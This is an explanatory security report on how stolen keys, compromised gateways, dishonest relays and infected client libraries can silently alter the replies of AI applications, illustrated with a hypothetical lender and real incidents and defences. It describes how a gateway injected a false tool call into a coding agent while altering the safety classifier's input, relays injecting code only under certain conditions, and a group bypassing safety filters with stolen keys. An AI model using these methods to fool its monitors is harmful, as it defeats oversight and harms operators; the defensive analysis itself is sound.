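# Compromised model, legal and financial APIs in AI applications: how stolen keys lead to altered outputs, and how to detect and recover

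## The outside services in an AI application and the keys that open them

An AI application is a computer program that uses a trained model, usually a large language model (LLM), for part of its work. Many developers rent the model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their application sends each request over the internet to that company's machines. They often buy other data the same way, such as the current text of a statute, an exchange rate or a credit score. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of threats to these systems, defines an LLM system as a set of software components, which may include databases and interfaces to other programs, and argues that a security assessment has to cover all of them.

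An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or work from another. The company that runs the outside service is the provider, and the organisation that runs the application is the operator. When an API stops working, the operator usually finds out within minutes. A compromise can be much harder to notice, because someone who gains the power to change the content of the replies can do so while the application still receives well-formed answers and no errors. Such a change is a silent alteration. A stolen key sometimes gives a thief that power but often does not, depending on which key it is and what else the thief controls.

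A hypothetical lender processes 2,000 loan files a day, and its application uses three outside services for each file. A financial API supplies a benchmark rate, currently 4.00%, which the lender uses to set the loan's interest rate. A hosted language model reads the file and drafts the terms in a single call. A legal API checks whether the legal provisions cited in the draft are in force.

### One loan file, out and back

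The application first fetches the benchmark rate. It then builds a request to the model containing the lender's instructions, the loan file, the rate and a list of actions the model may request. It sends an API key with the request, a secret string that gives anyone who presents it the same access as the account it belongs to. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that every API call involves at least two identities, the calling software and the end user behind it. The key usually identifies only the software. A copied key works as well as the original unless the operator has restricted its use, for example by listing the network addresses from which the provider will accept requests.

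The request travels over an encrypted connection, usually secured with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Rescorla's *RFC 9846* sets out the current version. Before the application sends any data, the two ends carry out a handshake. The server usually proves its identity with a certificate and a signature, and each side contributes fresh values from which both derive secret keys for that connection. They then encrypt everything they send. The client should now know which server it has reached, only the two endpoints should be able to read the data, and any change made on the way should be detected. The standard aims to preserve these properties even against an attacker who completely controls the network. Somebody who taps the lender's internet line can see little beyond roughly how much data passes.

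All of this holds between two endpoints. For the lender's model call, the far endpoint is a gateway, and the model provider is beyond it.

A gateway is software, usually run by the operator, that holds provider keys and forwards calls to several providers. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use gateways to manage keys in one place, choose between models, cut costs, fall back on a second provider when the first fails, and hide the differences between providers behind a single address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The application presents a credential that the gateway issued. The gateway checks it, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. When the reply streams back, the gateway passes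 it on and records the usage for billing.

So the lender's application never holds the model provider's key. A thief who copies the application's settings gets the gateway credential, but one who takes over the gateway gets every provider key in it. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend this kind of credential swap for traffic leaving an organisation, but warn of the "confused deputy" problem, where one caller tricks the gateway into using another caller's credentials. They advise running small gateways, ideally one per application, so that each holds fewer credentials.

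A relay does much the same job, but a third party runs it, often a reseller of model access. Researchers tend to call both "routers". People use relays because they are cheaper or get round regional restrictions, according to *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Luo and colleagues identified 25 where a custom address made sense, and 23 of those accepted the user's own credentials or a custom address. These figures don't measure how many users actually go through a relay.

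A gateway or relay has to end the application's encrypted connection and open a second one to the provider before it can forward a request. It therefore handles the whole exchange as plain text, including the prompt, the loan file, the reply and any instructions in the reply. Its software can read and rewrite any field, even though both connections are encrypted. The request looks ordinary to the provider because it comes from a valid account, and the reply looks ordinary to the application because it comes from the expected gateway. Xie and colleagues note that the application cannot tell from the outside whether that reply is the provider's or a substitute.

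Stronger encryption between the application and the relay, or between the relay and the provider, would not help here because nobody has broken the encryption. Luo and colleagues attribute the problem to the trust arrangement. The user lets the relay read messages so that it can route them but has never agreed to let it alter them, and the technology does not separate the two permissions. Encrypting everything from application to provider would separate them, but it would also hide the fields the relay needs for routing.

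### What the provider keeps, and what comes back

The provider's server checks the key, counts the request against the account's quota and runs the model. The reply can also depend on objects that the provider or a gateway stores, such as prompts, files, search indexes, fine-tuned models or settings. OpenAI's guide to managing permissions lists files, fine-tuning jobs and vector stores (searchable collections of documents) among the things a user may have permission to read or write. Suppose the lender stores its lending policy as a file with the provider, and the model uses it on every call. Anyone who replaces that file changes later replies without tampering with the connection.

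The kinds of objects stored with the provider change over time. OpenAI scheduled its reusable stored prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told developers to move the text into their own application code, where they have more control over review and versions. An operator that did so has to guard the prompt text in its own code rather than at OpenAI.

The reply may contain text, a tool call or both. A tool call is a structured instruction that the application carries out, such as running a command or making a payment. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the corresponding code, sends the result back to the model, and receives a final answer or further calls. The model only names the tool and fills in its inputs, while the application runs the code on the operator's side with whatever access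 it has.

For the lender, the tool call records the loan's amount, length and interest rate. The application sends the cited provisions to the legal API, waits for confirmation that they are in force, and enters the terms in the loan system. This completes the file without a second call to the model.

Luo and colleagues write a reply as a pair, *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the part the application executes. On a direct connection, the application has good reason to believe that *c* came from the model, because no third party handled it. A gateway on the path removes that reason, but the application still executes any *c* in the right format. Checking the format is worthwhile, and OpenAI recommends a strict mode that makes the model's tool calls fit the developer's definition. But a format check can't catch an altered number, because an interest rate based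 on 4.25% fits the definition as well as one based on 4.00%.

### What a stolen customer key does not do

A thief who copies the lender's key to the financial API can use it to request rates from the provider, but the key alone does not let the thief change the rate that the lender receives. The lender's own requests travel over separate connections and get their own answers. The key doesn't help anyone break into those connections, because TLS derives its secrets from the handshake, and the API key travels inside the encrypted channel with the rest of the request.

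OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* describes similar damage. A person with a compromised key gains access to the account's quota, which can lead to unexpected charges, an exhausted allowance, interrupted access and loss of data. The guide does not mention altering the replies that other people receive. An exhausted allowance could still stop the lender's 2,000 files for a day, which would be expensive, but everyone would notice the stoppage.

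"Loss of data" points to the exception, because some keys allow more than sending queries. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, a personal key created in a project gives access to that project and its resources, and project members can make requests that read or modify data. A thief with such a key still cannot alter a reply in transit, but may be able to change a stored object on which the next reply depends. This depends on the key's permissions, which OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* describes as full by default for keys that users own.

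### Four ways to change someone else's reply

To alter what another party receives, an attacker needs at least one of four things:

1. write access to stored objects or records
2. control of the path between provider and application
3. the ability to forge incoming messages
4. a breach of the provider itself.

Write access matters as much at data services as at model providers. If the lender's financial provider only publishes a rate, a customer's key can only read it. Some services might also let a customer keep its own table, with a row for each type of loan. A key with write permission could then set one row to 4.25%, and every file of that type would get the wrong rate even though the service was working correctly.

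An attacker can control the path by running a relay, taking over a gateway, or changing the setting that tells the application which address to call. TLS offers little protection against a changed address because it confirms that the application has reached the server named in the address, even if that server belongs to the attacker. An attacker who controls the path can also choose which replies to change. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found 9 of 428 third-party routers injecting malicious code.

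Many services offer webhooks, which are messages that the provider sends to an address at the operator when something happens, such as a change in the benchmark rate. These messages can be forged. The application acts as the server when it receives them, and TLS always authenticates the server but only optionally the client. In the usual set-up, the provider can therefore be confident that it has reached the lender, but the lender cannot tell from the connection who is calling. The application needs a separate check, typically a secret with which the provider marks its messages. A thief who has that secret can forge a message announcing a rate of 4.25%, and if the developers never switched the check on, anyone who knows the address can do the same.

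When an attacker breaches the provider, the operator's own keys hardly matter. The attacker changes the rate at its source, perhaps for many customers at once, so the lender can't correct the replies by replacing its keys.

One theft can lead to another. A stolen staff password may open the gateway's control panel, which gives the thief control of the path. After a leak, the operator therefore has to work out both what the thief has already spent with the stolen secret and which of the four it could lead to.

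### What a wrong rate costs the lender

Suppose the benchmark rate is 0.25 percentage points too high, at 4.25% instead of 4%, in 2% of the lender's files. Any of the four routes could cause this error. The loans average $400,000, and the lender passes the full benchmark rate on to borrowers.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected files per day | 2% of 2,000 | 40 |
| Extra interest per loan | 0.25% of $400,000 | $1,000 a year |
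| Extra interest from one day's files | 40 × $1,000 | $40,000 a year |
| Affected files after 21 days | 40 × 21 | 840 |
| Extra interest from those files | 840 × $1,000 | $840,000 a year |

These sums are simplified, with interest calculated on the full balance, no repayments and a lender that works every day of the week. The borrowers pay the extra interest at first, but the lender will presumably have to refund it and also pay for handling complaints and corrections.

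This could plausibly go unnoticed for 21 days. The average benchmark rate across a day's files rises only from 4.00% to 4.005%. A clerk who checks the rates in ten random files against a reliable source will find nothing wrong about four times in five (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82).

The $840,000 is a yearly amount, and it accrues until somebody corrects the loans. If interest starts on the day the lender processes each file, the borrowers have overpaid about $24,000 by day 21, because the average affected loan is then less than two weeks old. The lender can still avoid nearly all of the loss if it can identify which 840 of the 42,000 files it processed in those three weeks have the wrong rate.

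## How keys are stolen and what each one lets a thief change

Thieves collect API keys from published code, from machines running infected software, and from the gateways and relays that handle them. They don't need to target the lender in advance to use any of these routes.

### Keys in public code and apps

Developers often type a key into a program while testing it, then publish the program with the key still inside. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The total includes passwords and certificates as well as API keys. About 1.28 million of the secrets were for AI services, a rise of 81%.

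Better detection probably explains part of that rise. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. Some of the leaked keys will have stopped working. OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. GitHub blocks many common types of key before they become public, but it takes time to add keys from new companies. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model company, in 2025.

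Other secrets keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. An operator can't assume that a key leaked long ago has expired or that the provider noticed the leak.

Leaks of keys for supporting services, such as web search and tools for building agents, grew five times as fast as leaks of keys for the main model companies. GitGuardian is particularly concerned about tokens for Coze, a tool for building AI agents, because they often carry broad permissions over the whole account. A thief who wants to change what an application does may find such a token more useful than a model key.

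Anyone who downloads a mobile app can extract a key stored inside it. It is safer for the app to call the operator's own server, which keeps the key and makes the model request. Staff also expose keys by pasting them into messages. Of the leaks GitGuardian examined inside companies, 28% began outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

### Infected packages

Most programs include packages, ready-made code that other people maintain. A malicious package runs with the same access as the program that includes it, so it can read any key the program can read.

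On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two infected versions of LiteLLM, a gateway, on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Their code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for remote logins and environment variables, then sent what it found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. OpenAI recommends storing API keys in environment variables, which are settings kept outside a program's code. This keeps the keys out of published code, but a malicious package on the same machine can still read them.

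LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that its developers used in their release process. Trend Micro links the attack to a wider campaign by a group called TeamPCP, which did not specifically target AI companies. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because of the keys a gateway holds.

Exposure depended on how an operator installed the software. Anyone who requested the latest version while the infected ones were available could have received one, and so could anyone using another package that relied on LiteLLM. Operators running the official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the gateway) were not affected, because that image fixes each package at a chosen version. The infected versions first appeared more than five hours before 16:00 UTC that day, and LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check whether they were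 exposed.

The official image gave no such protection on October 21, 2026, when LiteLLM's release system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a container image. The signature was genuine because the attacker had compromised the release system itself. Operators who stayed on an earlier version were safe, as were enterprise customers on a private release.

The October version stole credentials and also loaded tools for running commands remotely. Someone who can run commands on a gateway may be able to control what passes between the provider and the application. An operator that ran this version therefore has to consider altered replies as well as stolen keys.

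Shai-Hulud 2, an earlier attack, spread through malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one file would have left several copies. Build servers, which test and release software automatically, made up 59% of the machines, so an inventory that covers only staff laptops would miss them.

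### Gateways and relays

A thief can also exploit a flaw in the gateway itself. In 2026, LiteLLM learned through a bug bounty programme that its code for checking incoming API keys allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker disguises database commands as ordinary input. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had the flaw, and later versions fix it.

Keys can leak from a gateway without any attack. In an incident dated March 18, 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom safety checks caused its gateway to log request headers, including API keys in readable form. The keys were visible to administrators in spending records and to anyone with access to the monitoring system. Model calls kept working normally, so the application's behaviour would not have revealed the leak.

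Relay owners can also use the secrets that pass through their systems. Liu and colleagues sent monitored cloud credentials through the 428 third-party routers they studied. Seventeen routers used those credentials, and one took cryptocurrency using a private key the researchers had exposed to it. An operator that sends traffic through a relay should treat any password or key in a prompt as exposed, along with the API key used for the call.

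### What thieves have done with stolen keys

In known cases, thieves have mostly used stolen keys to run models at the owner's expense or sold the access. Security companies call this LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for the credentials. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, repeats the group's figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day for some victims and as much as $1 million in total for others. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

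The best-documented legal case concerns a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four defendants two months later. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members gathered customer credentials exposed in public sources. Some members built tools, and others supplied the tools and access to paying users, who generated images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network used stolen API keys to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, bypassed the safety filters, and generated thousands of harmful images.

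Microsoft writes that the group "altered the capabilities" of the services, which refers to bypassing safeguards for the network's own users. Microsoft's announcement describes no change to what the keys' rightful owners received.

Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI API keys to see what would happen to it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that they posted it on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share access. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) with the model GPT-5.4. They also ran more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Credentials appeared in the traffic of at least one session, so people who use stolen access can evidently expose their own secrets. The test used a single key posted where people were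 looking for free access, so it doesn't show how soon a key in an obscure code repository would attract attention.

Some criminals look for unprotected AI servers instead of leaked keys. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions against decoy systems between December 2025 and January 2026, and traces an operation that found open services, checked that they worked, and resold access to them. Other criminals use stolen keys directly. The security company Bitsight found that such keys power an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums, as reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026).

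There appears to be no publicly known case of a thief using a stolen customer key to alter the outputs another party received. This is probably due in large part to money, since stolen access to a model is easy to sell, whereas altering a lender's rates benefits only someone who can profit from the wrong loans. But known cases are also a biased sample, because an owner will be billed for $100,000 of stolen usage but may not normally look at anything that would reveal one changed sentence in a stored policy. The lack of a known case is a reason to treat this use of keys as uncommon, but the permissions that would allow it exist, and an operator can check them.

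### Listing the keys and their powers

The check starts with an inventory. GitGuardian recommends that organisations be able to say which non-human identities (keys and accounts used by software) they have, who owns them, and what each can reach. To find out which keys could change an application's outputs, the operator needs a little more detail:

1. List every key shown in each provider's control panel and in the gateway. Then search code, build servers, settings and messages for copies, and include webhook secrets.
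2. For each key, record the owner, the project and the permissions that the provider has actually granted, which may be much wider than the application's use of it.
3. For each permission to write, list the stored objects it covers and mark those that the live application reads.
4. Find out how the application refers to each marked object, and whether the content behind that reference can change.
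5. Note whether the key can create other keys, add users or change security settings.

The fourth step determines whether a thief needs further access. Some references point to a fixed version, which the application keeps using until a developer changes the reference, even if somebody creates a new version. Other references are labels, and the application uses whatever the label points to at the time of the call. A thief who can change what the label points to does not need to change the application.

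### What an OpenAI key can change

An OpenAI key can perform an action only if both the key's permissions and its owner's role allow it. For example, a key with full permissions can't write files if its owner is a project viewer, because that role allows only reading them.

The project member role, which most developers have, is much less restricted. It can read and write prompts, files, vector stores, fine-tuning jobs and webhooks. A new user-owned key has full permissions by default, so a thief who copies one from a project member can normally change all of these resources.

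Many operators give an application a service account, which belongs to the project instead of a member of staff, so the application keeps working when an employee leaves. But by default, OpenAI lets a service account's key read and write every API resource in the project. The window for creating the key doesn't show the permission settings, so somebody has to narrow them afterwards.

**Vector stores.** When the application names a vector store in its request, OpenAI's search tool gives the model passages from that store that seem relevant. Suppose the store holds the lender's policy, which requires adding 2.00 percentage points to the benchmark rate. A thief with write access could replace that document with a version that requires 2.25 points. The application would pick up the change on its next relevant search, because the store's name stays the same. The change would affect only loan files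 whose searches return the altered passage, which makes it harder to spot.

**Files.** Each uploaded file has its own identifier, and OpenAI's interface lets users create, read and delete files but not edit them. If the application requests a particular file by its identifier, it won't use a false copy uploaded by a thief, and deleting the original would cause an error. The thief in the lender's case gets around these limits by changing which files are in the vector store.

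**Prompts.** OpenAI's permission table still lists stored prompts, which the company has been retiring. An application that specified a prompt's version number kept using that version. Otherwise it received the current version, so a thief who changed the current prompt changed the instructions for every later call that didn't specify a version. The same can happen with gateways and other tools that store prompts.

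**Fine-tuning.** A fine-tuning job trains a model further on examples and produces a new model with a new name. A thief could create a model that gives bad loan terms, but the lender's application would keep calling the old one. The thief would also need to change the model name in the application's settings or, if the lender uses a gateway, the gateway's rule for which model to call.

**Webhooks.** Permission to write webhooks lets a thief register another address to receive notices about events in the project. This may reveal when jobs finish, but it doesn't change the notices that the lender receives. The thief needs the secret for the lender's existing webhook to forge those.

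Only organisation owners can change OpenAI's lists of permitted IP addresses or its settings for mutual TLS, which requires the client to prove its identity too. A project member's key therefore can't be used to switch off those protections. But project members can manage their own API keys, so after a theft the operator should replace the stolen key and check for others it doesn't recognise.

### Prompts in the operator's own database

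Moving prompts out of a provider's account only helps if their new location is better protected. In March 2026 CodeWall, which sells automated security testing, published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an account of an attack on Lilli, an internal AI system at the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall says its AI agent found part of the API that required no login and used SQL injection to gain read and write access to the live database.

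The database held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions for how the model should answer. CodeWall reports finding 95 configurations, including both prompts and model settings, across 12 types of model. It argues that an attacker with write access could have rewritten the prompts with a single database command, changing Lilli's advice without a software release. CodeWall does not report changing any prompt, and it did not need a stolen key. A stolen database password with the same write access would carry the same risk.

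McKinsey fixed the flaws within about a day. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* repeats the firm's statement to The Register that an outside investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. The statement is about reading client data, so it doesn't settle whether an attacker could have changed the prompts.

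Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, considers the flaw credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged the problem and fixed it quickly. He is less convinced by the claimed scale, because CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof and didn't separate the records the agent could have reached from those it read. He also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, since that depends on whether the operator logs database changes and keeps old versions of its prompts.

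The Lilli case is therefore reasonable evidence that a real company kept its prompts where an outsider might have been able to change them, but not that anyone changed them.

### Legal, document and financial services

A thief cannot use a stolen key to a search-only legal database to change its contents, just as a stolen key could not change the lender's benchmark rate at its source. The thief may still be able to read confidential records that the subscription covers.

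Document services often store customers' own material. Docusign, which businesses use to send contracts for electronic signature, lets customers save templates. Suppose the lender's application creates each loan agreement by naming a template. A thief with a credential that allows template editing could change the clause on early repayment. Every new agreement would then contain the altered clause, even though the application sent the same request as before. Agreements already sent would keep the old wording.

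Stripe, which processes payments, lets customers use either a standard secret key, which has wide power over the account, or a restricted key, which can have no access, read access or write access to each type of record. An application that only displays past payments needs read access, while one that issues refunds needs write access.

An application can also refer to a Stripe price by either a fixed identifier or a movable label. The amount in an existing price record can't change, so an application that uses the record's identifier keeps charging the same amount. Stripe calls the label a "lookup key", though it isn't a secret, and lets customers move it to a different record. If an application finds its price by this label, a thief with write access could move the label to a new record with a different amount, and the application would charge that amount without any change to its code.

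The lender can therefore tell little about the danger of a stolen key from the label "financial API". It has to ask each supplier whether customers can store or edit anything, and whether the lender's own key allows this.

### Forged event messages

A thief with a stolen webhook secret can forge event messages but can't log in to the provider or edit its records.

In the usual arrangement, the provider and the operator share a secret, *k*. For each message, the provider calculates a short tag from the secret, the time and the text, using a function called HMAC:

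tag = HMAC(*k*, time + message)

The provider sends the tag with the message. The operator's server recalculates the tag with its own copy of *k* and accepts the message if the two match. Someone without the secret can't produce the right tag, and any change to the message makes the tag wrong. The time lets the server reject old messages that someone has recorded and resent.

All of this fails if a thief has *k*, because the thief can calculate a valid tag for any message and any time. By checking the tag, the lender can confirm only that the sender knew the secret. Malicious packages of the kind that infected LiteLLM search environment variables for secrets, and the webhook secret is often stored there with the API keys.

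The lender can make a forged message much less useful by treating any message about a new rate as a reminder to check. The application ignores the number in the message and requests the current rate from the provider over its own connection. A forged message then causes one unnecessary request, and the answer is still 4.00%. This doesn't help if the thief also controls that connection or has changed the record at the provider. The application must also limit how often it checks, or a flood of forged messages could use up its quota.

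### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Narrow permissions are the best place to start because they limit the damage however the thief got the key. The lender's live application needs its OpenAI key only to send model requests and search one vector store, not to change the store. A separate key, kept on another machine, can update the lending policy when staff approve a new version. A thief who steals the first key can use up the lender's quota but can't change its policy.

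The "Read Only" setting probably won't work for the live application, because OpenAI's table lists creating a response as a write action. The lender would need the "Restricted" setting, described in OpenAI's instructions for assigning key permissions, and would have to choose access for each resource. Those choices need testing, because a missing permission will stop the application. Role changes can take up to 30 minutes to take effect, so a test straight after a change may give the wrong result.

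Separate projects limit the damage when a key needs broad permissions. Developers might test new prompts in one project while the live application uses another. OpenAI keeps files and other storage within one project, and users can't move them to another, so a leaked test key can't replace the live documents. But other projects can use fine-tuned models from the default project. The drawback of separate projects is that staff have to upload and update documents in each one.

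Address allow-lists and mutual TLS make a copied API key harder to use, because the caller must also connect from a permitted address or hold the private key that matches the operator's certificate. Either measure could stop a stranger who found the API key on GitHub. Neither is enough to stop malicious code running on the lender's server, which can send requests from the permitted address and may also be able to use the private key.

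Short-lived credentials, which might expire after an hour, make old copies useless. They protect a quota better than they protect stored objects. A thief who wants free model access loses it when the credential expires, but altering the lending policy may take only a minute. The false document stays in the store after expiry and affects new loan files until someone removes it.

OpenAI's spending limits address only the cost. A limit may only track spending unless the operator turns on a separate setting that stops requests. Even then, charges may slightly exceed the limit. If a thief reaches a hard limit on the live application, the lender's own calls in that project stop too, so the limit avoids a large bill but may cause an outage.

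| Key or secret | What a thief can do with it | Main remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key limited to requests | Use the quota and run up charges | Address allow-list | Staff must update the list whenever the application's addresses change |
| Model key with full project permissions | Also change documents and other stored objects | Narrow permissions, with a separate key for updates | Staff must work out and test what each task needs, and a mistake can stop the application |
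| Test key that also opens live data | Change objects that the live application reads | Separate projects | Staff must maintain documents, keys and limits in each project |
| Read-only key to legal or financial data | Read data and use up the allowance | Address allow-list, if the supplier offers one | Moving to new servers can interrupt access |
| Document or financial key that can write | Change templates, prices or other customer records | Narrow permissions, plus mutual TLS where available | Staff must issue and renew certificates, and an expired one stops calls |
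| Webhook secret | Send false event messages that pass the check | Request the current record before acting | Each event needs another API call and a short delay |
| Cloud or build-server credential | Possibly collect many other keys or change the application | Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | Releases depend on the service that issues the credentials |
| Gateway administrator key | Possibly redirect calls and control the path | Short-lived login with a second proof of identity | A fault in the login system can lock staff out during an emergency |

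## How replies are rewritten between the provider and the application

To raise the interest rate in the lender's tool call, an attacker must reach a point where software handles the reply as readable text. There are four such points after the reply leaves the provider: the lender's own gateway, a relay, a false server whose address someone has put in the application's settings, and the code library that makes the call. In all four cases, the application gets a well-formed reply. The cases differ in what the attacker needs beforehand and what an investigator can find afterwards.

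### A stolen administrator key

A gateway's administrator can change replies using features built for legitimate purposes. LiteLLM, for example, can load callbacks, pieces of code that run at set points in every request, which operators use to log traffic or apply their own rules. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that a callback can read and rewrite every request and reply, and that callbacks loaded from the settings file never appear on the administrators' screen. An administrator who checks only that screen would miss a malicious callback.

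Changing the settings file requires access to the gateway's machine, but an administrator key can also provide that access. LiteLLM lets administrators register tool programs, which the gateway starts on its own machine. Obsidian Security found that administrators could still use this feature to run commands on the machine in version 1.88.0, and regards this as a trade-off rather than a bug. It advises operators to treat an administrator account as equivalent to access to the machine.

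Someone who steals the administrator key therefore doesn't need a software flaw. The *LLM Heist* disclosure, published on the security blog Embrace The Red in August 2026, covers this case.

Attackers can access some gateways without stealing a key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways, of which 9.6%, or about 295, accepted the default master key or required no key. Operators can check their own gateways for this in a minute. The scan could not reach gateways inside private networks, and some of the 295 may have been abandoned tests, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies are exposed.

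In older versions, an attacker could also start from an ordinary employee's gateway account. Obsidian Security found that users could create a key and choose its permissions, which the gateway stored without checking them against the user's role. With such a key, a user could become an administrator and then run code on the gateway. The company reported the flaws on February 19, 2026. Version 1.83.14, released on April 25, was the first to fix them all.

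The company then demonstrated an attack by someone who controls the gateway. A developer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where a classifier, rather than a person, approves each action. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a false tool call. Claude Code ran it, and the attacker gained control of the developer's computer.

The classifier failed because its request passed through the same gateway, which altered the classifier's input so that the action looked acceptable. The gateway also removed the false tool call from the next request to the provider, so the model received no sign of it.

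The lender would repeat this mistake if it asked a second model to check its loan terms through the same gateway, because an attacker there could change both the terms and the verdict. A check in the lender's own code would be more useful, since the application already has the benchmark rate and could calculate the correct interest rate, then compare it with the one in the tool call.

### A changed service address

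The application usually reads the address of its gateway or provider from a settings file or an environment variable. To redirect the calls, an attacker needs permission to change that setting. A stolen login to the server, the code repository or the system that releases new versions could be enough.

The application then connects to the attacker's server, which has a valid certificate for its own name, and sends its API key with the first request. The attacker can use that key to forward the request to the real provider, then edit the answer before returning it. If the provider accepts the key only from the lender's network addresses, forwarding from elsewhere fails and the attacker has to produce the answers. This is easy for the financial API, which returns a single number, but fairly hard for a loan file that needs a capable model.

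Criminals are already trying to change these addresses on gateways. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports more than 2,000 requests to decoy gateways between April and June 2026, meant to make the gateway send its own master key to an attacker's machine. Most of the requests did not target the part of LiteLLM that a 2024 fix protects.

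These attackers wanted the key, and their requests didn't alter any replies. But a key from a real gateway would have given them the administrator access described above. The figure counts attempts on decoys, so it doesn't show how many real gateways exposed their keys.

### An infected client library

A client library is a package that builds the application's requests and reads the replies. It runs inside the application and handles each reply after TLS has delivered it intact. An attacker who controls the library can change replies without a key to the gateway or the provider, or send requests somewhere else.

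OSV's *Malicious code in agent-free (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, describes five packages from one account that impersonated AI coding tools. One of them, agent-free, redirected each request from the provider to the attacker's server, along with the user's API key, prompt and code. Later builds also stopped checking the server's certificate.

OSV's entry describes the theft of keys and code and does not mention altered replies. But every reply the users received passed through the attacker's server, which could have altered it.

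Operators can avoid some impostors by checking a package's name and publisher. That would not have helped with the malicious LiteLLM release of October 21, 2026, which came from the real publisher. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to a single exposed key:

- **May 27:** A settings file in a public code repository exposed the master key to a platform that LiteLLM used for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed and removed the file, but they did not revoke the key.
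- **October 10:** An attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's code there. The attacker used it to collect two engineers' tokens as well.
- **October 21:** The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

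LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Wang thinks an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

The release went out at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM froze it on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20. The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM.

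Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Wang reports that the attacker had also looked mainly for keys to models inside LiteLLM's own systems. This fits the usual trade in stolen access. Martin found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

### Dishonest relays

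Customers choose to send their traffic through a relay, so its owner doesn't have to steal anything. Liu and colleagues measured how often owners abuse this access. They bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, an account of the study, describes the test. The researchers registered with each relay, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and carried out every tool call that came back. They found:

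| Behaviour | Relays |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
| Of those nine, did so only under certain conditions | 2 |
| Touched planted Amazon cloud credentials | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted private key | 1 |

One of the two conditional relays acted only after 50 requests. The other acted only when an agent was working without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either relay with a few simple questions would have found nothing wrong.

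Nine in 428 is about 2%, but that rate doesn't apply to established gateways. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that the researchers took a convenience sample from grey markets, where trouble is most likely. Many sellers there are anonymous and unregulated. A known company has different incentives because it could lose its reputation and contracts. The rate is even less relevant to a gateway that an operator runs itself, where the main danger is an intruder.

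The paid group is also too small to give a useful estimate of how common dishonest paid relays are. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, finding one dishonest relay among them would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

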